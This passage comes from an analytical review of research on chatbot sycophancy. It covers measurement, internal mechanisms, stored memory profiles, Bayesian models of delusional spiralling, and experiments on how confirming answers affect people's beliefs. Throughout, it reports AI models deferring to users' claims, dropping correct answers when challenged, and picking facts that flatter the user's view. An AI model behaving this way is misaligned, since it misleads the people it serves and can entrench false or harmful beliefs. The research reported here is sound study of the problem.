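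Suppose a model assigns the right answer 20 times the probability of a particular wrong one. A user then claims that the wrong answer is correct, and the ratio drops to 4. The model still answers correctly, although the claim has cut the ratio by a factor of five. If a less certain model starts with a ratio of 3, the same fivefold cut lowers it to 0.6, and the model gives the wrong answer. The claim influenced both models equally, but a researcher who counts only changed answers would conclude that the less certain model is sycophantic and the other is robust.

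With this measure, Yao and colleagues found that after pretraining alone, every model deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Preference training can't have caused this deference, because the models had not yet been trained on ratings. Later training mostly changed how strongly the models deferred and made them firmer in their answers.

When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only been pretrained kept most of their answers, while every model with later training changed more of them. If the objection named another answer, most of the models with later training changed high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones. That looks more like compliance than weighing evidence, because changing a high-confidence answer should require a good reason.

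This seems to clash with the table, where pretrained models have the highest scores for giving way to objections. But the two tests differ a lot. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to arguments and citations, and had another model grade free-form answers, which were often malformed for pretrained models. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and read probabilities directly. Neither result settles when models start giving way.

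Ruth's message has her claim in it from the start, so it calls on the kind of deference that models already have after pretraining.

### Requests for support, and where the opinion takes effect

A stated hypothesis can also work as a request. If Ruth writes that she suspects cheese and asks about the research, a helpful assistant might reasonably assume that she wants research on cheese and headaches, and might start with the studies that found a link. *SyPS* (2026) tested how much such cues matter by changing the wording around a fixed social scenario. Wording that sought validation or applied emotional pressure tended to increase sycophancy, while wording that raised the opposite view tended to reduce it. *Sweet Talkers* cites a finding by Kim and Khashabi (2025) that models give in more readily when the exchange looks like conversational feedback than when it looks like an evaluation task.

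These experiments show that wording changes the answer, but they don't show that the model treats the wording as a request. A model that only produced likely continuations would probably respond the same way.

One result suggests that a pull towards coherent text is not the full explanation. In three of the five comparisons by Gupta and colleagues, models were more likely to adopt the user's answer after giving their own than before giving one. A pull towards coherence should have made them stick to what they had already written.

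Wang and colleagues studied where in the model a user's opinion takes effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it would give if it stopped at each one. In the early layers of Llama 3.1, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong answer was clearly ahead. The right answer pulled ahead in later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but when the user had stated one, the user's wrong answer pulled ahead instead, from around layer 19 of 32. "Overriding" is therefore a slightly misleading word for this effect, since the right answer never had a strong lead.

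The researchers then ran the same question with and without the user's opinion, and copied the model's internal activity at a late layer from one run into the other. In Llama, copying from the run without the opinion reduced agreement with the user by 36%, and copying in the other direction raised it to 47%. The same method worked in Qwen 2.5, the only other model they tried it on.

The swap is direct causal evidence that late-layer activity carries the effect of the user's opinion. It doesn't explain why training produced a model that works this way, so it isn't an alternative to the other explanations. A swap near the end of the network is also less informative than it sounds, because the activity there already almost determines the answer.

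Their questions all had a right answer, and the mechanism may differ for matters of opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions had fairly distinct internal patterns in Llama 3.1 but more similar ones in Gemma 3. A correction aimed at one kind may therefore fail to reduce the other in some models. Cleaning up the training data doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy either. *FIGS* (2026) points to studies in which carefully filtered data still produced it, under both instruction tuning and preference training.

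### Long conversations and stored memory

A chatbot's input includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. If it told Ruth earlier that cheese was a likely trigger, that reply is part of the text it continues. An answer that treats the cheese theory as established fits that text better than one that reassesses the evidence.

To test directly whether a model's earlier agreement makes it agree more later, a study would rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies, leave the user's messages unchanged, and compare the replies that follow. Most studies of long conversations instead vary how hard the user presses. Yao and colleagues cite several in which repeated objections overturned more answers than a single one, but those results don't show whether the model's earlier agreement had any effect.

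Many chatbots also have a memory, which stores a short profile of the user and adds it to later conversations. If the profile records that Ruth thinks cheese causes her headaches, her view could be in the prompt even when she asks a neutral question in a new conversation.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of context with 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks, the students asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one, each in a single continuous conversation that averaged 90 queries. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without these conversations or a profile drawn from them. A language model judged whether each answer pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

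The profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, increasing agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full conversations, but its change with the profiles was not significant. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the effect did not depend on the user's views, because even artificial conversations unrelated to the student made Llama 4 Scout 15% and Gemini 9% more agreeable.

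The students also compared explanations of political topics that two of the models wrote with and without access to the students' conversations. The explanations written with access reflected a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views accurately, and the difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Of these measurements, this one comes closest to selected support, because an explanation can lean toward a student's views without endorsing anything or containing a false sentence.

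Jain and colleagues compared chatbots' answers with and without context. They did not study factual accuracy or track whether agreement rose from day to day, although Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes their result as a loss of accuracy in longer conversations. For Ruth, the finding is that a stored profile can make some models more agreeable, while at least one newer model seems not to have this problem.

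### The two-way account of belief amplification

Dohnány and colleagues proposed that the feedback loop runs both ways. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *An Echo Chamber of One* to explain why some people develop delusions during intensive chatbot use. In their version, the user shapes the model's output turn by turn, and a sycophantic, humanlike chatbot shapes the user's beliefs in return. They contrast this with a social media feed, whose influence they see as largely one-way.

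That contrast is probably too sharp, since feeds also respond to what people click on. But a chatbot can write new text supporting a belief that nobody else holds, while a feed can only show what someone has already posted.

The evidence for the full process is thin. Au Yeung and colleagues say it consists of media reports, individual case reports and early observational data, and that nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis. They also cite a benchmark of simulated conversations in which every model tested reinforced delusions to some degree, and the models offered help in only about 40% of the cases that called for it. The simulated users had no beliefs to change, so the benchmark tests only how stated beliefs affect a chatbot's output.

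### Whether "sycophantic" is the right word

Germani and Spitale call language models "complacent", by which they mean that a model tends not to question what the user says because its training data, reward signals and design favour agreement. They think calling a model sycophantic is a mistake, because a sycophant flatters someone to gain an advantage and, they argue, a language model has no interests or aims.

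Their main concern is who gets blamed. People who call models sycophantic may start to see flattery as a character trait of the model and try to train it away without looking at the incentives that produced it. Developers, however, can be sycophantic in the ordinary sense if they keep a product agreeable so that users come back. Yang and colleagues reach a similar view of responsibility from their experiments. If instruction tuning matters more than ratings, a model's sycophancy depends more on which examples developers choose than on what users like.

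Whether researchers call this behavior "sycophancy" makes little difference to how they measure it. Germani and Spitale suggest measuring how often a model accepts a false premise, how often it corrects one unprompted, and how stable its answers are when the question is reworded. Researchers who use the word "sycophancy" already measure much the same things, and defining it as a tendency to fit answers to the user's view doesn't imply that the model has a motive.

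"Complacent" also fits some of the findings badly. Wang and colleagues found more agreement with "I believe" than with "they believe", but a system that only failed to question its input should accept a wrong claim equally often in both cases. A model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects is also doing more than leaving a claim unchallenged.

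## Weighing the answer: how far confirming text should move a belief

Suppose Ruth reads a chatbot's answer that describes two trials that both linked cheese to headaches. She can calculate exactly how much more confident to be if she knows how likely she was to receive that text if cheese causes headaches, and how likely if it doesn't. She can easily get these probabilities wrong, because they depend on how the chatbot selected what to include.

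### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, a belief of 75% to odds of 3, and a belief of 99% to odds of 99. Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change them:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a trial would report a link 60% of the time if cheese causes headaches like Ruth's, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. A reported link then has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, so it multiplies her odds that cheese is the cause by 1.5. A trial that finds no link divides those odds by 1.5. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely under both hypotheses and should not change her belief.

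In the earlier example, two of the five trials found a link, and the chatbot mentioned only those two. If Ruth starts at 50%, the two trials multiply her odds by 1.5 each, raising them to 2.25, a belief of 69%. All five would lower her odds to 0.67, a belief of 40%. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in reaching 69% she mistakenly treats two selected trials as if they had reached her by chance.

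### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths analyse an extreme version of this mistake. Their user has several hypotheses and states one, chosen at random with probability proportional to how strongly she believes it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the statement and return an observation from the real world. After enough of these observations, she would favour whichever hypothesis predicts the world best. The sycophantic chatbot instead returns an observation she would expect to see if her stated hypothesis were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the observation came from the world.

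Write p(h) for her belief in hypothesis h, and p(d|h) for the probability of observation d if h is true. She states h* with probability p(h*), and the chatbot then produces d with probability p(d|h*). Her overall chance of seeing d is therefore

m(d) = Σ p(d|h*) p(h*), summed over every h* she might state.

By Bayes' rule, her new belief in h after seeing d is p(d|h) p(h) / m(d). The same m(d) appears here because it is also how probable she thinks d is. To find the average new belief across many such users, multiply by the chance m(d) of seeing each d and add up:

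average new belief in h = Σ m(d) × p(d|h) p(h) / m(d) = p(h) Σ p(d|h) = p(h).

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1. So the average belief stays the same in this and every later round, and the calculation doesn't depend on what is true.

Individual users do move. Take 100 people who are torn evenly between cheese and wine as the cause of their headaches, so that 50 name each, and suppose that each reply favours the named cause 60% of the time with a ratio of 1.5. Of the 50 who name cheese, 30 get a reply that favours it and rise to 60%, while 20 get one that favours wine and fall to 40%. Their average belief in cheese is now 52%. Among those who named wine it is 48%, so the average over all 100 is still 50%. If everyone keeps naming the same cause, 50 people eventually become almost certain of cheese and 50 of wine. (The final split is the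 same if people choose again each round according to their current belief, although some will then end up certain of a cause they didn't name first.)

Batista and Griffiths point out that this can happen even to a user with no confirmation bias. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot samples from the world. If she knew that it sampled from her guess, she would see that the reply was equally likely whether the guess was true or false, so the correct ratio was 1.

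Real chatbots do take some of their material from the world, though, and this model has no setting for that.

### A chatbot that chooses which fact to mention

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, mix honest and sycophantic replies. They wanted to explain delusional spirals, in which people grow confident in a false belief over a long chatbot conversation. Their user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round of conversation has four steps:

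1. The user states a view, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
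4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The bot only supports whatever she said last, with no goal of persuading her of anything in particular. If she gradually comes to believe something false, it is because of the repetition.

Chandra and colleagues modelled two kinds of sycophantic bot. An inventing bot may misreport a fact if that supports the user better. A factual sycophant can only choose which of the two facts to report, and must report it accurately. They also modelled two kinds of user. The naive user is certain that the bot is impartial. The informed user knows how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic. She starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and revises this estimate along with her belief about vaccines.

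The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates. Each conversation ran for 100 rounds and began with the user 50% sure of the false view. The researchers counted how many conversations made the user at least 99% sure of it at any point.

With a naive user and an inventing bot, this almost never happened at π = 0. It was already significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 it happened in half of all conversations. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about the truth, so users become sure of one view or the other depending on what they happened to say early on.

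A bot that sometimes invents facts at random also misled naive users, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. This comparison applies the two-arrow test in a simulation. The random bot still affects the user's belief, but its replies don't depend on that belief, so the difference in how often the two bots mislead users is the effect of the feedback.

Restricting the bot to true facts helped the naive user a lot, but spirals still became more common as π rose, with a significant increase from π = 0.1. Warning the user helped even more. With a bot that invented facts, the informed user's spiral rate was above the baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell again from 0.6, since a bot that always agrees is easy to spot. Combining the warning with a factual bot worked slightly worse than the warning alone, with rates above the baseline from π = 0.2. Chandra and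 colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do.

Chandra and colleagues show most of these rates only in charts. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model independently and reported some of the numbers. With an inventing bot, 44.5% of naive users ended up at least 99% sure of the false view at π = 0.8, and 50.6% at π = 1. Among informed users, the figure stayed below 0.2% at every π tested. Konigsberg ran only 50 rounds and counted only final beliefs, so these figures leave out users who reached 99% but later fell back below it. The informed-user results also rest on 800 to 1,500 runs per setting, too few to check the small increases that Chandra and colleagues found with 10,000.

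### Twelve confirmations and a tipping point

None of the following arithmetic comes from Chandra and colleagues' paper, though it uses only their settings.

To the naive user, each confirming reply has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 to 2/5, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, she needs twelve more confirmations than contradictions to pass 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Twelve bring her odds to about 130 to 1, while eleven bring them to about 86 to 1.

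Suppose her view is false. An impartial bot will then show her a supporting fact 40% of the time, so over ten replies she gets about two more facts against her view than for it, and she tends to drift towards the truth. A factual sycophant can support her view unless both facts contradict it, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so it can support her in the other 64% of replies. Over ten replies she gets nearly three more facts for her view than against it, and she tends to drift away from the truth even though everything the bot tells her is true.

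However, the 64% applies only in rounds where she voices the false view. When she voices the true one, the bot looks for a fact that supports it, and shows her a misleading fact only if both facts it drew are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. A user at 50% voices each view half the time, so her overall chance of a misleading reply from a fully sycophantic bot is the average of 64% and 16%. That is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot.

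If a run of bad luck makes her lean towards the false view, she will voice it more often and get more support for it. When her belief in the false view is q, her chance of a misleading reply from an always-sycophantic factual bot is 0.16 + 0.48q, which passes one half when q reaches about 71%. She tends to drift back to the truth below that level and away from it above.

The tipping point is higher if the bot is sycophantic only some of the time. For a factual bot, it disappears when the sycophancy rate π is below about 0.42, because even a user who is certain of the false view will see more facts against it than for it. For an inventing bot, it disappears below about 0.17. Spirals can still happen at these low rates, but they need a longer chance run of evidence for the false view.

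The table gives the chance that a naive user who starts at 50% ever reaches 99% confidence in the false view if the conversation has no time limit.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Inventing bot | Factual sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Within 100 rounds the rates would be somewhat lower, mostly where the drift is weak and users' beliefs move slowly. Konigsberg's simulated 44.5% and 50.6% are close to the calculated 44% and 50%. When π is 0.5 or higher, making the bot truthful prevents 70% to 80% of the spirals, a bigger benefit than the paper's phrase "not a complete cure" might suggest.

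It is hard to say which row describes real chatbots. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50% to 70%, an order-of-magnitude estimate based on *SycEval*. But most of the sycophantic responses in that test were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Neither the total rate of sycophantic responses nor the 14.7% that went from right to wrong measures π, which is how often a chatbot chooses the fact that best supports the user. The table includes a row for 0.15 because the result depends heavily on π, and its real value is unknown.

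### What selected support is worth to someone who knows about the selection

A reader can correct for selection if she knows how it works. Suppose she knows that a factual bot always looks for support for her view among two facts. If the view is true, the bot finds support 84% of the time, and if it is false, 64% of the time. A reply that supports her therefore has a ratio of 84/64, or 1.31, rather than 1.5. A reply that doesn't support her means the bot had nothing better to offer. This happens 16% of the time if she is right and 36% if she is wrong, so it counts 2.25 against her. (These corrected ratios aren't in the paper either.)

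Suppose she keeps putting the same view to the bot, and seven of ten replies support it. On the naive reading, she has four net confirmations, which give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and a belief of 84%. On the corrected reading, her odds are 1.31⁷ divided by 2.25³, or about 0.59, which is a belief of 37%, so the same replies should have made her doubt the view. Under this kind of selection, more than about three in four replies must support her view before they count in its favour.

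A chatbot trained on thousands of papers about headaches can draw on far more than two facts. If it could pick from ten facts of the same quality, it would find support for a false view 99.4% of the time and for a true one 99.99% of the time. A supporting reply would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.006. Finding no support would count about 58 to 1 against the view, but it would hardly ever happen.

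Selected facts mislead a reader who treats them as a random sample, but she can still learn something from them if she corrects for the selection. When the bot has two facts to choose from, a reader who makes the right correction learns slightly faster from the factual sycophant than from an impartial bot, because each reply gives her information about both facts. With ten facts, even a perfect correction can't recover much, because nearly every reply would look the same whether she was right or wrong.

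A bot that invents evidence and always agrees is even less informative. Its replies are equally likely whether the belief is true or false, a ratio of exactly 1, so an informed user who recognises the bot stays at 50%. This may partly explain why she is a little more vulnerable to a factual sycophant. She has good reason to keep listening to it, so bad luck can still mislead her.

### How ideal the "ideal Bayesian" is

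The phrase in the paper's title has spread more widely than the model behind it. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* covers the result under the heading "Even a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion", and overstates what an ideal Bayesian is by describing one as someone who by definition should be immune to manipulation. Bayes' rule only guarantees that a person combines her assumptions and her evidence consistently. If she has a false assumption about where the evidence comes from, perfect updating can steadily move her beliefs in the wrong direction.

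The naive user is ideal only in that she does the arithmetic correctly. She assigns zero probability to the bot being sycophantic, so even a hundred replies in a row that agree with her can't make her suspicious. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this and call her "naïve" throughout, but all the high rates in their results are for this user.

The informed user is a fairer test of the title, and the paper doesn't mention a strict limit on how often she can become confident in a false view. Suppose many conversations start at even odds, half about a true view and half about a false one. If the user's model of the bot is right, her confidence is accurate on average, so the view is true in at least 99 out of 100 conversations in which she reaches 99% confidence. For every conversation about a false view that reaches 99%, at least 99 about a true view must do so too. Even if every conversation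 about a true view reaches 99%, at most 1 in 99 conversations about a false view can.

This limit of about 1% holds whatever replies the bot chooses and however long the conversation lasts. It is an average over the user's prior on sycophancy, which here gives equal weight to all rates from 0 to 1, so the chance at a particular rate could be higher. Konigsberg's figures, all below 0.2%, are well under the limit. Even a user who correctly believes that her bot is impartial has a 0.8% chance of eventually reaching 99% confidence in the false view, just from an unlucky draw of facts. On average, then, sycophancy can add at most about 0.2 percentage points to that risk.

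Chandra and colleagues explain the informed user's vulnerability with an idea from economics called Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions even from a judge who knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The analogy is sound, and it shows why it matters how sure the judge must be before she convicts. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor could design an investigation that implicates all 50 guilty defendants and 5 innocent ones. The judge would convict all 55, because 50 out of 55 is 91%. If she required 99%, the prosecutor couldn't get any innocent defendants convicted without losing the other convictions.

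If a user starts at even odds and has a correct model of the bot, the chance of reaching confidence c in a false view is at most (1 − c)/c. That limit is 1 in 99 at 99% confidence, 1 in 9 at 90% and 1 in 3 at 75%. So a correct model protects strongly against near-certainty in a false view, but much less against fairly confident mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase matters at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is a good reason to worry about rare harms, but the results for informed and naive users still differ, even though the paper's title covers both.

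They also describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how robust we should expect people to be, as does The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. This doesn't follow, because a stubborn person who ignores everything the chatbot writes will never spiral because of it, and someone who gives each reply a tenth of the weight it deserves won't spiral within 100 rounds. Both are worse reasoners than the naive user and would learn less from an honest source, but they are harder to mislead. Ideal updating gives the most accurate beliefs when the user's model of the source is right, but it doesn't minimize the chance of one particular error.

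Real users probably fall somewhere between the naive user and the informed one. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how language models handle persuasion, cites research in which people allowed for an adviser's motives in a nearly Bayesian way, and other work in which listeners failed to notice that speakers could exploit how they would interpret a message. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Knowing that a chatbot flatters evidently doesn't ensure that a user discounts its agreement by the right amount. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusional spirals made the news, had both come to suspect their chatbots of flattery and carried on anyway.

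### Extensions, criticism and what the models leave out

Most published responses to the model extend it rather than dispute it. Konigsberg added a listener who talks to the user afterwards and assumes the user is an ordinary honest source. When a naive user had talked to a fully sycophantic bot that could invent facts, the listener's average belief in the truth after ten rounds of conversation was 11.4 percentage points lower than when the user had talked to an impartial bot. With an informed user, it was 9.8 points lower. Restricting the bot to true facts reduced the effect by about 85%. Konigsberg concludes that informed users protect themselves but pass on nearly as much bias as naive ones, because their moderate views don't sound suspicious.

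The simulation doesn't support that explanation, since the listener trusts both kinds of user completely and never checks whether a view sounds suspicious. A simpler explanation fits the numbers. At full sycophancy, half the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, while informed users stay near 50%. The average belief is about the same in both groups, so the average message is too. Informed users therefore pass on largely ignorance, which the measure counts as bias because its baseline is people who talked to an impartial bot and mostly learned the truth. This is a real loss to the listener, but it is different from adopting a false belief.

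Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, offer a rival model. They object that earlier work explained how users slide into delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies, which is a little hard on a paper with 10,000 simulated conversations per setting. Their own approach describes belief by a single quantity H, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the delusional view. If the user has no prior leaning, it changes over time at the rate

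aH − 2r sinh H.

The feedback term, aH, pushes H further in whatever direction it already points. The sinh term pulls the user back towards even odds, and r sets its strength. The gain a is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery, so it has two factors, like the loop gain g. There is a sharp threshold at a = 2r, like the one at g = 1. Below it, a small shift away from even odds dies away, but above it even odds become unstable and the belief moves to one of two resting points, one on each side of even odds.

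The resting beliefs in Ghosh and colleagues' model are less extreme than their description of convictions as "unshakeable" suggests. When the gain is twice the threshold, as in one of the cases they plot, solving the equation gives a resting belief of about 90%. Reaching 99% would take a gain nearly eleven times the threshold. They also model an informed user by setting the taste for flattery close to zero, which removes the feedback by assumption. Chandra and colleagues instead derive how much protection a warning gives. Ghosh and colleagues consider a sycophantic bot that sticks to facts harder to counter than one that invents things. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, that was true only for informed users, while naive users were much safer with the factual bot.

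All of these models reduce a belief to one question with two answers, and The Decoder notes that the simulations don't show how often such spirals happen with real people and current chatbots. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the naive user gets one fact per reply and gives every fact equal weight, so a surplus of support always strengthens her view. Real answers contain more than one fact, and a real reader may already know most of the supporting arguments, so a single objection she hadn't thought of can outweigh them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that a chatbot gave people 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but their choices moved away from that leaning on average.

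## What confirming answers do to people's beliefs

The models in the previous section are based on assumptions about how a person reacts to a source that favours her view. Experiments with real people have had mixed results on whether confirming answers strengthen that view. Much of the variation is due to differences in what else the chatbot told people and what the researchers compared it with.

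### Number sets that fit the guess

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of Wason's number puzzle run by GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The chatbot supplied the sets of numbers, and participants could not propose their own. Everyone saw 2, 4, 6 in the first of three rounds and another set in each of the other two. Participants wrote down what they thought the rule was and how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100.

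The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version chose sets that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who guessed "increases by two". The disconfirming version chose sets that fitted the rule but broke the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third version ignored the guess and worked through a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sets to choose, and an "agreeable" version had instructions to validate people and make them feel intelligent.

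| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who got random sets were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot raised people's confidence by only about 5 points, although Batista and Griffiths describe sycophantic AI as "manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt". Confidence in the random group fell by 57 points on average, so people must have been at least that confident after seeing only 2, 4, 6. Most of the false certainty therefore existed before the chatbot supplied any evidence, and the default version left it in place. The random sets removed it, although seven in ten people in that group still didn't find the rule.

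In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who have just seen their theory fail may be the most likely to quit. But the difference in dropout can't explain the result. If everyone missing from the random group had kept the same confidence, average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points. If a fifth of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would have been about 24%, still four times the default group's.

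The confirming and disconfirming groups did not differ significantly in discovery, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted that they would. The paper's headline result, the difference between the default and random versions, came from an exploratory comparison. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it changes what the experiment seems to show, because random examples helped much more than examples chosen to contradict a guess. One possible reason is that examples chosen to rule out one guess may not rule out the next. Someone who sees 2, 8, 14 can drop "increases by two" and settle on "increases by equal steps", whereas a random list soon rules out both.

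It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was responding to people's guesses at all. After 2, 4, 6, a set like 8, 10, 12 is the obvious continuation whatever the user has written, so a chatbot that always offered one would produce the same results. Showing one participant's sets to another, as in the two-arrow test, would settle this. Praise did not appear to make things worse. Users of the agreeable version found the rule 11.8% of the time, more often than the default group, though the difference could be due to chance.

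The puzzle was abstract, nobody had a stake in the answer, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. People may react quite differently when the subject is a long-held political opinion.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people's attitudes and confidence in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group used it without special instructions, another used a version told to affirm their views on gun control, and a third used a version told to question those views. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their attitude and their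 certainty before and after the conversation.

The affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbot had the opposite effect. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal health care.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, is the most useful for understanding why. The researchers compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or only disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove how much they enjoyed the conversation. The selected trials are therefore probably a greater risk to Ruth's judgment than the compliment about how well she knows her body.

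These effects come from chatbots instructed to take a side. Conlon and Schwardmann, reviewing the same work, note that the standard models had no effect on political attitudes. This substantially limits what the experiments imply about ordinary use, at least for opinions as settled as those on gun control.

### Quarrels with other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who had fallen out with someone. They first tested 11 models on three sets of personal questions and statements, and report that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to mean percentage points, because the human endorsement rate in one set was zero, and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. That set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the site's users had already judged the poster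 to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of those cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

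After the live conversation, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair things. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right. They were presumably smaller for real disputes because people know more about their own quarrels and have already made up their minds about them. In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after the endorsing replies, compared with 75% after the critical ones.

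The study had no neutral group, so the gap of 1.04 could mean that endorsement made people surer, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as quiet approval. This suggests that a chatbot can encourage someone just by failing to object, but without a neutral comparison, the size of the harm is unknown.

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply about a dispute came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, yet it influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much. Making the reply sound warm or mechanical had no effect on that judgment either. People who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more.

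In a personal quarrel, unlike in research, the chatbot gets only one side's account and can't look up the other's, so the user supplies nearly all the evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The chatbot also has only Ruth's memory of the cheese evening, but in her case there are published trials that don't depend on her account.

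### Students with faulty code

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to research. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two small machine-learning programs, each containing four planted errors, with 10 to 15 minutes per program. Before starting, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that went along with mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, and a separate model identified the misconceptions in each message.

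Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not significantly better than leaving the code alone. The students could run their code and see its scores at any time, so they had evidence that didn't depend on their beliefs. One student got a confirming but irrelevant answer, then spent several turns fixing the code that came with it, and later explained that "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

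Students answered a quiz about the program before and after using a chatbot. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, but a score that weighted each answer by confidence did. Unlike the agreeing chatbot, the correcting one shifted students' confidence towards correct answers, especially where they had started out wrong. This suggests that agreement left misconceptions in place, much as the default chatbot did in the number puzzle, rather than creating new ones.

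Correction didn't always work. One student insisted that a model with only six features couldn't be overfitting, or learning its training data too closely to work on new data. The chatbot told him directly that the model was overfitting, but he ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

In pilot tests, Bo and colleagues also found that the two chatbots behaved similarly when students typed an open question such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", because the question revealed little about what the student believed. The researchers had to encourage students to state their hypotheses before the chatbots behaved differently. The size of the effect won't carry over to ordinary chatbots, because the study used 24 students from one university and a chatbot built to agree with errors, but the finding about how questions are phrased might.

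### Answers that pull people away from their first view

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the largest test that included people with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and what to predict for the stock market. Another research team had assembled the tasks, so Conlon and Schwardmann are unlikely to have picked ones to suit their result. For each decision, people first indicated which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

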